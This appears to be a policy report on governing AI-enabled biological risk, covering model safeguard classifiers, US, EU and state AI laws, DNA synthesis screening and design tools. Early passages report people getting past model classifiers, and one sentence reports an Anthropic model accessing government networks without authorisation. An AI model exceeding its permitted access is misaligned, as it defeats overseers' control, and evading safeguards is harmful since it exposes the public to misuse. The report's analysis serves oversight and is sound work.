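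This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 different ones would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once at that rate. Real attempts aren't independent, but a classifier still needs account monitoring behind it, which should catch the conspicuous pattern of repeated failures. In a public challenge Anthropic held soon afterwards, four participants got through every level.

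Most of the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues, however, reported little difficulty getting past the safeguards of 2025. They weren't trying to build a weapon, and much sensitive information falls far short of a usable plan, but the result suggests that protection wasn't strong everywhere. Even a good classifier can fail because it isn't switched on, as happened when Anthropic's was left off for contractors.

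### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know their systems better than any regulator does. They see the traffic, can test a model with its safeguards removed, and learn about new ways around a classifier before outsiders do. They can also act quickly. Within two days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had changed the behavior of a classifier meant to stop people from using the model to build rival AI systems. Anthropic updated the biology classifier 59 days after launch, which was slower, but few legislatures could have amended a statute in that time. A law prescribing the June version of that classifier would have kept harmless health questions blocked.

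Developers also have some commercial reasons to be careful. A developer whose model helped cause an epidemic would lose customers, staff and political goodwill. SecureBio notes that developers already face legal risk if their models contribute to real harm. Anthropic, at least, has accepted a visible disadvantage by releasing its best public model in a form that professional biologists could not use. Safeguard techniques are still changing, and the Frontier Model Forum expects that research may replace some that look promising now. On this view, a statute would add paperwork to precautions that the leading companies already take, and might lock in the wrong ones.

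The argument is persuasive about who should design and operate the safeguards, but much weaker on who should set the minimum standard and check whether a company meets it.

Developers' safeguards vary. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs were the only kinds of safeguard in every member's published framework. Purpose-trained classifiers, monitoring for abuse over time and staged release each appeared in only some frameworks, and identity checks were still a proposal. Some companies have since gone further, but an attacker needs only one capable model with weak protection. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly contains a finding that not all developers have reported consistently or sufficiently, and calls for standard, mandatory reports.

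Developers also assess their own safeguards. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists testing before release, work with outside experts and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has orderly procedures, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get past the classifiers. The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, and without a published miss rate, outsiders can't tell whether a classifier is better or just less strict.

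Competition discourages strict safeguards. Paying customers notice immediately when a legitimate question is blocked and can take it to another company, while any attack that a correct block prevents goes unseen. A developer with strict safeguards therefore loses biologists to one with lax safeguards, even if both would prefer that everyone be strict. A common minimum standard would remove that disadvantage, which gives careful developers a reason to want one.

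The largest gap is between a developer's potential losses and everyone else's. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does about $875 billion of harm, and one that kills the 2.5 million he assumes does about $22 trillion. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond some point neither reputation nor liability gives it a reason to take more care. A developer that weighed only its own losses would spend too little on preventing the worst outcomes, however well it understood its model.

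### What law already requires

The EU AI Act has the most demanding rules in force. Since August 2025, its strictest duties for general-purpose models have applied to those with "systemic risk", which any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to have. Developers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the parameters. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers together as one of four risks that signatories must always assess and report on to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

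The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act against model developers began in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU can therefore require better biological safeguards, but the Act sets no numerical standard for them.

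California passed a lighter AI safety law, SB 53, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have imposed liability for serious harm and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced models and describes its approach as structured transparency that builds evidence for later rules.

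Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* summarises the duties under California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework every year. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. The law protects whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The statute names expert-level help with a biological weapon as one route to such harm.

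SB 53 lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the law does not specify any safeguards, so the company decides what to promise and could promise less next year. A penalty of $1 million is also small compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. In July 2025, when both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that they would make developers publish how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows the Attorney General to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.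 Much like California's law, it treats biological weapons as one source of catastrophic risk that the published framework must address.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or injury, for an event to count as a critical safety incident. If a classifier had been off for months but nobody was hurt, that would not normally qualify. This gap matters for biology because biological attacks are so rare that near misses are almost the only incidents regulators could learn from. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal draft, would not require actual harm.

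Most of what the federal government asks of AI developers is voluntary. The main exception is incident reporting. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials could use the time to test for biological risks, though a developer that refuses access breaks no rule. The government can apply pressure in other ways, and that same month it used export controls against Fable and Mythos. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

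President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) reached an accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, built on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have since agreed that each will set up an internal safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December, with no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for controls and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Outside auditors could fix the problem of companies assessing themselves, but here each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and no law obliges it to act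 on the findings.

AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that in October the administration began requiring all AI companies to report and fix security incidents, after an Anthropic model had accessed government networks without authorisation. A federal body called the Superintelligence Force oversees the rule, but the penalties for ignoring it are unclear. The rule may also not cover a biology classifier that fails without a security breach.

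### What Congress is considering

None of the federal proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most substantial proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

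| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

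The three proposals cover dangerous models in general, so the amount of biological testing would depend largely on what the regulator asked for. SAFE AI, the only one with a Republican backer, is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, and several generations of frontier models could appear in that time. However, Hashim and colleagues expect its emergency power to halt a model to apply almost immediately.

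Federal proposals have quickly moved away from overriding state AI laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with sponsors from both parties, would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That month, in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the related Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state AI laws. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so passing a weak federal standard would be much less dangerous.

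### What each instrument would add

Disclosure is the least burdensome policy tool and the one governments have already adopted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. For biology, disclosure would add more if developers had to report the share of harmful requests their safeguards let through, the share of harmless requests they block, and any near misses. Some details would have to go to the regulator in confidence, since publishing weaknesses would help attackers. But a company can meet a disclosure requirement while keeping poor safeguards.

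Mandatory outside testing adds an independent check. It suits safeguards better than capabilities, because testing safeguards doesn't require a laboratory or an estimate of the number of terrorists. Specialists can send a hosted model a confidential set of dangerous and harmless requests, count how many dangerous ones it answers and how many harmless ones it refuses, and repeat the test without warning. An inspector could have found within minutes that the classifiers were not running on a whole category of conversations, provided the inspection included that category.

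The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report published in August 2026, proposes a federal framework for models above stated levels of computing power and biological capability, with compulsory biosecurity evaluations before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and incident reports. A federal body, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would set the testing standards. Including a biological capability level is sensible because training computation alone is a poor guide to what a model can do in a laboratory.

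It is less clear who should run the tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, is quoted in Capitol Releases favouring competing independent verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. Another Belfer Center paper proposes that the government define the outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them. Accountability for outcomes works where failures are common, but a careless biosecurity auditor could go decades without an epidemic revealing its mistakes. The government would therefore have to test the auditors too, for example by checking whether they notice a fault it already knows about.

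The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from nothing. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An understaffed agency would either delay models or approve them without adequate testing. With so few companies to examine, paying for enough staff looks easier than creating a private industry.

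Legally required safeguards go further than voluntary ones because they apply even to developers that would have chosen none. A performance standard is better than a prescribed technique while techniques change this fast. The regulator could set a maximum miss rate on its confidential test, and publish how many harmless requests each developer blocks so that excess caution is visible too. This answers the developers' strongest argument, since they would still design the safeguards and could change them within days. The drawback is wrongly blocked research. The second Belfer Center paper regards both overreaching and weak rules as security risks, because the first could slow US biomedical innovation and the second could permit catastrophic misuse.

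Approval before release is the only instrument that takes the decision away from the developer before harm can occur. It is also the most disruptive, because a delayed model is unavailable to programmers, teachers and everyone else whose work has no connection to pathogens. A regulator could reduce this disruption by following Anthropic's approach to Fable, which was released with nearly all of biology closed off and opened up later. The regulator could let a model go on sale once outside tests show that its biology classifiers work, and require approval only for wider biological access. Researchers would still face some delay, so the scheme would need a managed access route ready at launch rather than months afterwards.

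Liability adds an incentive for developers to deal with dangers that no rule anticipated, but its limits in biology are severe. Victims might never learn which model an attacker had used, the attacker's deliberate crime complicates any claim against the developer, and the developer could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. The liability provision in the SAFE AI draft may not cover the main biological worry, which is a person deliberately using a model's advice. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

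People who otherwise agree are divided over a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that take specified precautions. SecureBio favours one for developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found, and the Belfer Center includes one in a package with tax credits and preference in government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology opposes a blanket safe harbour because, without liability for severe harm, breaching the other duties would have no consequences, though it admits that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part. A narrow safe harbour would reduce the disagreement. A developer could earn protection by passing current outside tests and correcting faults by a fixed date, and lose it for misleading the testers or failing to keep its safeguards running.

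## How to screen orders for synthetic DNA

In synthesis screening, a supplier checks an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before making or shipping anything. The check works the same way whether the buyer got the sequence from a chatbot, a design tool or a public database. An attacker therefore can't avoid it by switching to another company's AI model, as they could with safeguards on a single model.

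The idea of screening DNA orders predates the current concern about AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically, and describes US practice since then as a series of reactions. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop a shared, voluntary screening protocol, and the US health department published its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

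### Why DNA orders are a good control point

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a roadmap from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues in detail for intervening in the supply of synthetic DNA. Its authors work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds screening projects, so they are not neutral. They and their research partners spent several months comparing more than 200 other places to intervene, such as pipettes and safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

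Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, because a sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into a molecule. Restrictions on most other laboratory supplies would hinder only some kinds of attack, and an attacker could choose another. A DNA supplier also learns more from an order than most sellers do, because it sees the sequence as well as who is buying, and software can tell a piece of smallpox from the gene for a fluorescent protein.

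There are also few companies to regulate. About 200 worldwide make DNA as long as a gene, which is hard to produce accurately, and roughly 70% of them are in China, the United States and the European Union. This argument is weaker for shorter pieces, because IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make them. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of known providers of all kinds at more than 700, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Still, 700 companies are much easier to regulate than the nearly one million potential attackers in Righetti's AI scenario.

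### What happens to an order

Screening begins with "know your customer" checks, in which the supplier looks at the customer's institution, publications and any sanctions against them. In a guide, ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, recommends verifying a customer's legitimacy when they order certain benchtop synthesisers or a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

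Software then compares the order with a database of sequences of concern. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that, under the 2024 US framework, a stretch of DNA counted as concerning if its closest known match came from a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had an identical stretch. Harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with their dangerous relatives, so without this exception suppliers would flag many legitimate orders.

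When screening finds a match, a specialist reviews the order, because laboratories that develop vaccines and diagnostic tests have good reasons to order pieces of dangerous pathogens. The specialist judges whether the match is real and whether the customer has a credible use for the material. The supplier then ships or refuses the order, and reports it to the authorities if suspicion remains. Records of what each customer bought help investigators trace material later and can reveal a pattern across several orders that looked harmless separately.

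False alarms delay the customer's order, and the supplier has to pay someone to investigate. Suppliers have also lacked a common definition of what to flag, so they risk losing customers if they flag too much and may break a future law if they flag too little. Only about 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause human disease, and few of those could do damage on a large scale, which narrows the problem. An industry consortium has already sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

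Checking sequences is cheap because free tools exist, but checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who places a single order, the human check adds 7% to 20% to the price and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2%. A credential that a researcher could earn once and show to every supplier would reduce the cost further.

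### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6 (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA). President Trump had ordered a new or revised framework in May 2025, and the policy came 15 months after his deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains the policy's main terms.

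Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another institution, will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with a system verified by NIST, the US standards agency. It must also check who its customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep its records for at least eight years. The health and agriculture departments will maintain a public list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

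| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest order to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence of screening | Supplier's own statement | Use of a screening system that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on sales | Rules on sales, and the machine must refuse jobs that no verified screener has authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI, and suppliers report unresolved concerns |

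The most valuable change is independent testing. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers chose their own tools and vouched for their own compliance. IFP reports that later tests found that some suppliers that claimed to screen orders did it badly. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and run adversarial tests on screening systems and suppliers.

The 2024 framework already included a 50-nucleotide limit. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that screening was due to start at 200 nucleotides in April 2025 and move to 50 in October 2026. In the second stage, suppliers would also have had to look for short sequences that a customer could join into a dangerous one. The May 2025 order put that timetable in doubt, so the United States may reach the 50-nucleotide limit up to a year later than planned.

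NSTM-6 has stronger penalties. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These penalties apply to the buyer. A supplier that fails to qualify loses federally funded customers but can still sell to others.

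A supplier can't qualify until NIST has verified a system for it to use, and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang 王方, 2026), a Chinese report of coverage in the journal Science, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy's concern that NIST has a great deal to do quickly and may not get the money. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues have done some of the groundwork in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, which compares screening tools on a shared set of sequences. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to postpone the purchasing rule or accept suppliers' own assurances again.

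### Buyers the policy leaves out

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. About 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding, by one estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The gap is larger than this figure suggests, because an attacker doesn't have to belong to a research programme.

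NSTM-6 makes it harder for such a person to buy DNA only if suppliers screen every customer. NTI finds that the policy encourages this but doesn't require it. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to use one procedure for all of them. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen every customer, according to Wang. A future administration could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

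### Why AI companies and DNA suppliers agree

Five months before the policy appeared, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Other signatories include executives of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and former senior US defence and biosecurity officials. The foundation organised the letter with the Institute for Progress, and it was released on 3 June (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026).

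The letter calls for requirements to check orders for sequences of concern, verify customers, and keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check. It calls the evidence on current AI-related threats "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI. This allowed sceptics such as Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, to sign it too.

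Each group also has its own reasons to support screening. Responsible DNA suppliers pay for screening and compete with companies that don't, so a mandate would remove their disadvantage. Biosecurity specialists wanted these checks long before chatbots existed. For AI companies, screening reduces the danger from their products while other businesses do most of the screening work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that NSTM-6 places its duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design tools.

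The letter shows that a legislator who proposed a mandate would have support from major companies it would regulate, which is unusual. But such broad agreement isn't evidence that screening works, and some signatories run companies that sell screening or other biosecurity products. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so badly written rules could protect the large suppliers from competition.

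### The bills in Congress

Federal law already makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon (Fortune, 2026). Two bills would also impose a duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to issue screening rules. According to ARI (2026), which supports the bill, the rules would require businesses that make and sell nucleic acids or the equipment for making them to screen all orders, whoever was paying. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill treats screening as an immediate measure to reduce risk while the government develops a wider biosecurity strategy.

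The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and also has supporters in both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the bill as being before the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's official title mentions only the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", while the Senate bill combines screening with broader reform of how agencies oversee biotechnology.

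NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. Its preferred bill would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screening systems. Unlike NSTM-6, the bill would not rely on federal funding as leverage, though NIST would still need money for the tests.

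Neither bill is law, and both will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI is already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress, which would require reintroducing the text. If a bill passed in spring 2027 and Commerce used its full year, private buyers would face no federal screening rule before spring 2028.

In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed three federal biology bills, the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026). The company also backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that requires independent safety evaluators. Its endorsements did not include S. 3741 or H.R. 10197. OpenAI presented the three biology bills as a way to keep AI from accelerating biological threats, but the titles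 of at least two of them refer to biological data.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including AB 1864, which covers DNA synthesis. Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September, according to GovBuddy (2026). Under the bill, according to a June analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1864 (Berman)* (2026), manufacturers may not make benchtop synthesisers in California, or sell them to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework. This condition applies regardless of who funds the customer.

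According to California Legislature's *AB 1864 (Berman)*, an analysis of the bill, the state rule specifies the September 2024 version of the framework and excludes any federal successor unless the legislature amends the law. The White House replaced that framework 36 days after the governor signed the bill. A future president therefore can't weaken California's rule by changing the federal framework, but the rule also can't pick up NIST's new tests automatically. Manufacturers may have to comply with two standards.

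### Progress in other countries

NSTM-6 applies only in the United States, as Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Science. Three other jurisdictions have taken up screening, and Mehta and Hopkins compare their progress as of early 2026.

| | Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | Published |
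| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private as well as public organisations | Stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

The EU proposal is the strongest as written. Member states would audit suppliers according to their risk and could fine them up to 5% of annual global revenue. Unlike NSTM-6, the US policy, it would cover private buyers. But NSTM-6 will probably take full effect first unless the EU moves unusually fast.

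Britain has named mandatory screening as a priority but still relies on guidance. IFP cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe estimating that British society would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. The net benefit would be £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. Most of the gain comes from preventing pandemics, so the estimate depends on uncertain forecasts of how often they would otherwise occur.

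China matters more than any of these three because it has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA. It has no national screening policy, although major suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the voluntary consortium. US purchasing rules may have some influence there. US buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers will have to meet the rules to sell to those with federal funding. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool for this reason under the 2024 framework.

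Mehta and Hopkins think making screening a condition of access to the US market could extend it to roughly half of global orders. To reach that share, foreign suppliers would have to screen their customers outside the United States as well. The condition would not affect companies that have no interest in American customers, and an attacker abroad would look for those companies.

### What share of bad orders screening could catch

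Jaime Yassif, a former vice president of NTI's biosecurity programme, has cited an estimate that members of the voluntary consortium hold 80% of the global market. Yassif reasons that, if that is right, about one order in five goes unscreened. This figure describes orders from ordinary customers better than those from attackers, who can choose a supplier that doesn't screen and would find a tiny one as useful as a large one.

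The targets for 2030 in IFP's roadmap are that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% of companies screen and that each of them catches 90% of bad orders. If attackers picked a company at random, screening would catch 72% of their orders (0.8 × 0.9). Another 20% would go to companies that don't screen, and 8% would get past companies that do.

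Real attackers would look for weak suppliers. If half of them find a company that doesn't screen and order from it, while the rest choose at random, screening catches only 36% of first orders. If all of them find such a company, screening catches none, and better software at the other companies makes no difference.

Buyers can also try again after a refusal. The table shows how often a buyer eventually gets the DNA under different assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, the buyer picks a supplier at random each time, independently of earlier choices.

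| Buyer | Gets the DNA |
|---|---|
| Gives up after one refusal | 28% |
| Tries up to three suppliers | 63% |
| Keeps trying, but each refusal leads to a report that stops the buyer half the time | 44% |
| Knows a supplier that doesn't screen half the time, and otherwise gives up after one refusal | 64% |
| Always knows a supplier that doesn't screen | 100% |

If flagged orders were not reported, a buyer who never gave up would always succeed eventually. Reporting them causes more than half of these persistent buyers to fail, even with no improvement in the screening software. This supports the part of NSTM-6 that sends flagged orders to federal authorities, provided the authorities have staff to follow them up.

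IFP describes a fuller model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, in which some attackers also lose their nerve before ordering. In that model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only after 50% to 60%. The simple calculation shows a similar pattern. If reports stop half of refused buyers, going from 10% to 20% stops about five additional persistent buyers in every hundred, and going from 70% to 80% stops about ten. The benefit does not jump at 80%, which the roadmap describes as a target and not a threshold.

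The roadmap therefore adds a condition that attackers shouldn't be able to tell which suppliers screen. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in US cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is probably too optimistic. A professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a tracker, but someone planning a single attack makes far fewer purchases and has more time to investigate each seller.

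NSTM-6 may make it easier for an attacker to find out which suppliers screen orders. Researchers need a public list of certified suppliers to obey the rule, but an attacker could use the same list to see which companies to avoid. The attacker still couldn't be sure about the other companies, because some of them may screen too. A law that covered every US supplier would largely solve the problem, because an attacker would then have to assume that any of them might screen.

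### Machines, split orders and other routes

Benchtop synthesisers let users make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. NSTM-6 deals with new machines, but Gronvall notes that many are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. IFP considers the number in use small for now. That limits the danger and also makes this the easiest time to act, because manufacturers can build screening into a new machine far more easily than they can add it to thousands of old ones. A separate IFP report on benchtop machines recommends security certification and standard screening for the chemicals they use. Checks on those chemicals could also reach older machines, because their owners have to keep buying them.

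As of November, nobody appeared to be working full-time on securing these machines, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update by Sentinel Bio staff (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026).

Split orders are harder to detect. Esvelt warns that someone could spread a purchase over several suppliers so that none of them sees anything alarming. Monrad and colleagues now think that screening only gene-length orders is insufficient, because techniques for joining short pieces have improved. Lowering the minimum length screened to 50 nucleotides helps, and at least one tool can screen pieces as short as 30 with few false alarms. But a short piece carries less information than a whole gene, and no single company can see what its competitors have sold. Suppliers would have to share information through a clearinghouse, and so give an outside body details of customers' unpublished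 work. Efforts to build one are at an early stage.

AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening tools, and vendors have issued fixes. IFP still puts getting more suppliers to screen ahead of further work on these gaps, because an attacker can order from one of the many suppliers that don't screen. That priority makes sense for 2026, but the case for it will weaken as more suppliers screen. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to routinely test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

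Some routes to a biological attack don't require synthetic DNA. Gronvall points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. Someone who already has a live pathogen can modify it or use it as it is, and IFP ranks controlling access to live pathogens as comparable in importance to screening DNA orders. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on these pathogens and on contract and automated laboratories. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help in natural outbreaks.

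## How to handle biological design tools and open-weight models

Safeguards on hosted models and checks on DNA orders both rely on a company seeing what a customer asks for. Once a university group posts a design tool online, or a developer releases a general model's weights (its parameters), no company can see what every user asks it to do, and nobody can recall the copies if it later proves dangerous. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) concludes that no single intervention can close the gaps this creates.

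Design tools and open-weight general models help different people. An open-weight general model answers questions in plain language, like a hosted one, so it matters most for novices and trained people who want advice without a developer monitoring them. A design tool generates biological sequences or structures, or predicts their properties, so it matters most for state programmes and skilled teams trying to create novel agents. Cheap design tools may also add to the risk of accidents. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), this mix of wider access and greater expert ability complicates the "one-size-fits-all" approach governments have taken to weapons of mass destruction.

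### Why existing rules miss design tools

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey commissioned by Sentinel Bio, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some frontier models. Universities built the vast majority. Most are small, and even the largest biology-specific training runs used only about 10^24 operations. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk at ten times that figure, and California's SB 53 applies at a hundred times. A law that defines dangerous models by computing power will therefore miss design tools. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data limits these tools more than computing power does, so lowering the threshold would not help much.

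Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that no binding requirement or standard framework exists for reducing the misuse of biological models. It also notes that most of these models pose no substantial risk and so have little need for safeguards, which makes the 1.4% figure less worrying than it sounds.

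The tools are also less open than people often assume. Developers published the code needed to run 58% of the models and the training data for 46%, but released the weights of only 23%. But withholding the weights gives less protection here than it would for a frontier model, because someone with the code and data can often afford to retrain a small model.

### What current tools can do

About half of the models in the survey design or analyse proteins and small molecules. A typical user picks a site on a disease-related protein and asks for a new protein that will bind to it. Many drugs work by binding to a protein in this way. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that researchers have used RFdiffusion, a free tool from the University of Washington, to design proteins that bind about as tightly as antibody drugs, and that the version released in December 2025 runs roughly ten times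 faster than its predecessor. Models trained on DNA have also helped scientists generate new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Hanke and colleagues note that this raised concern about similar work on viruses that infect people.

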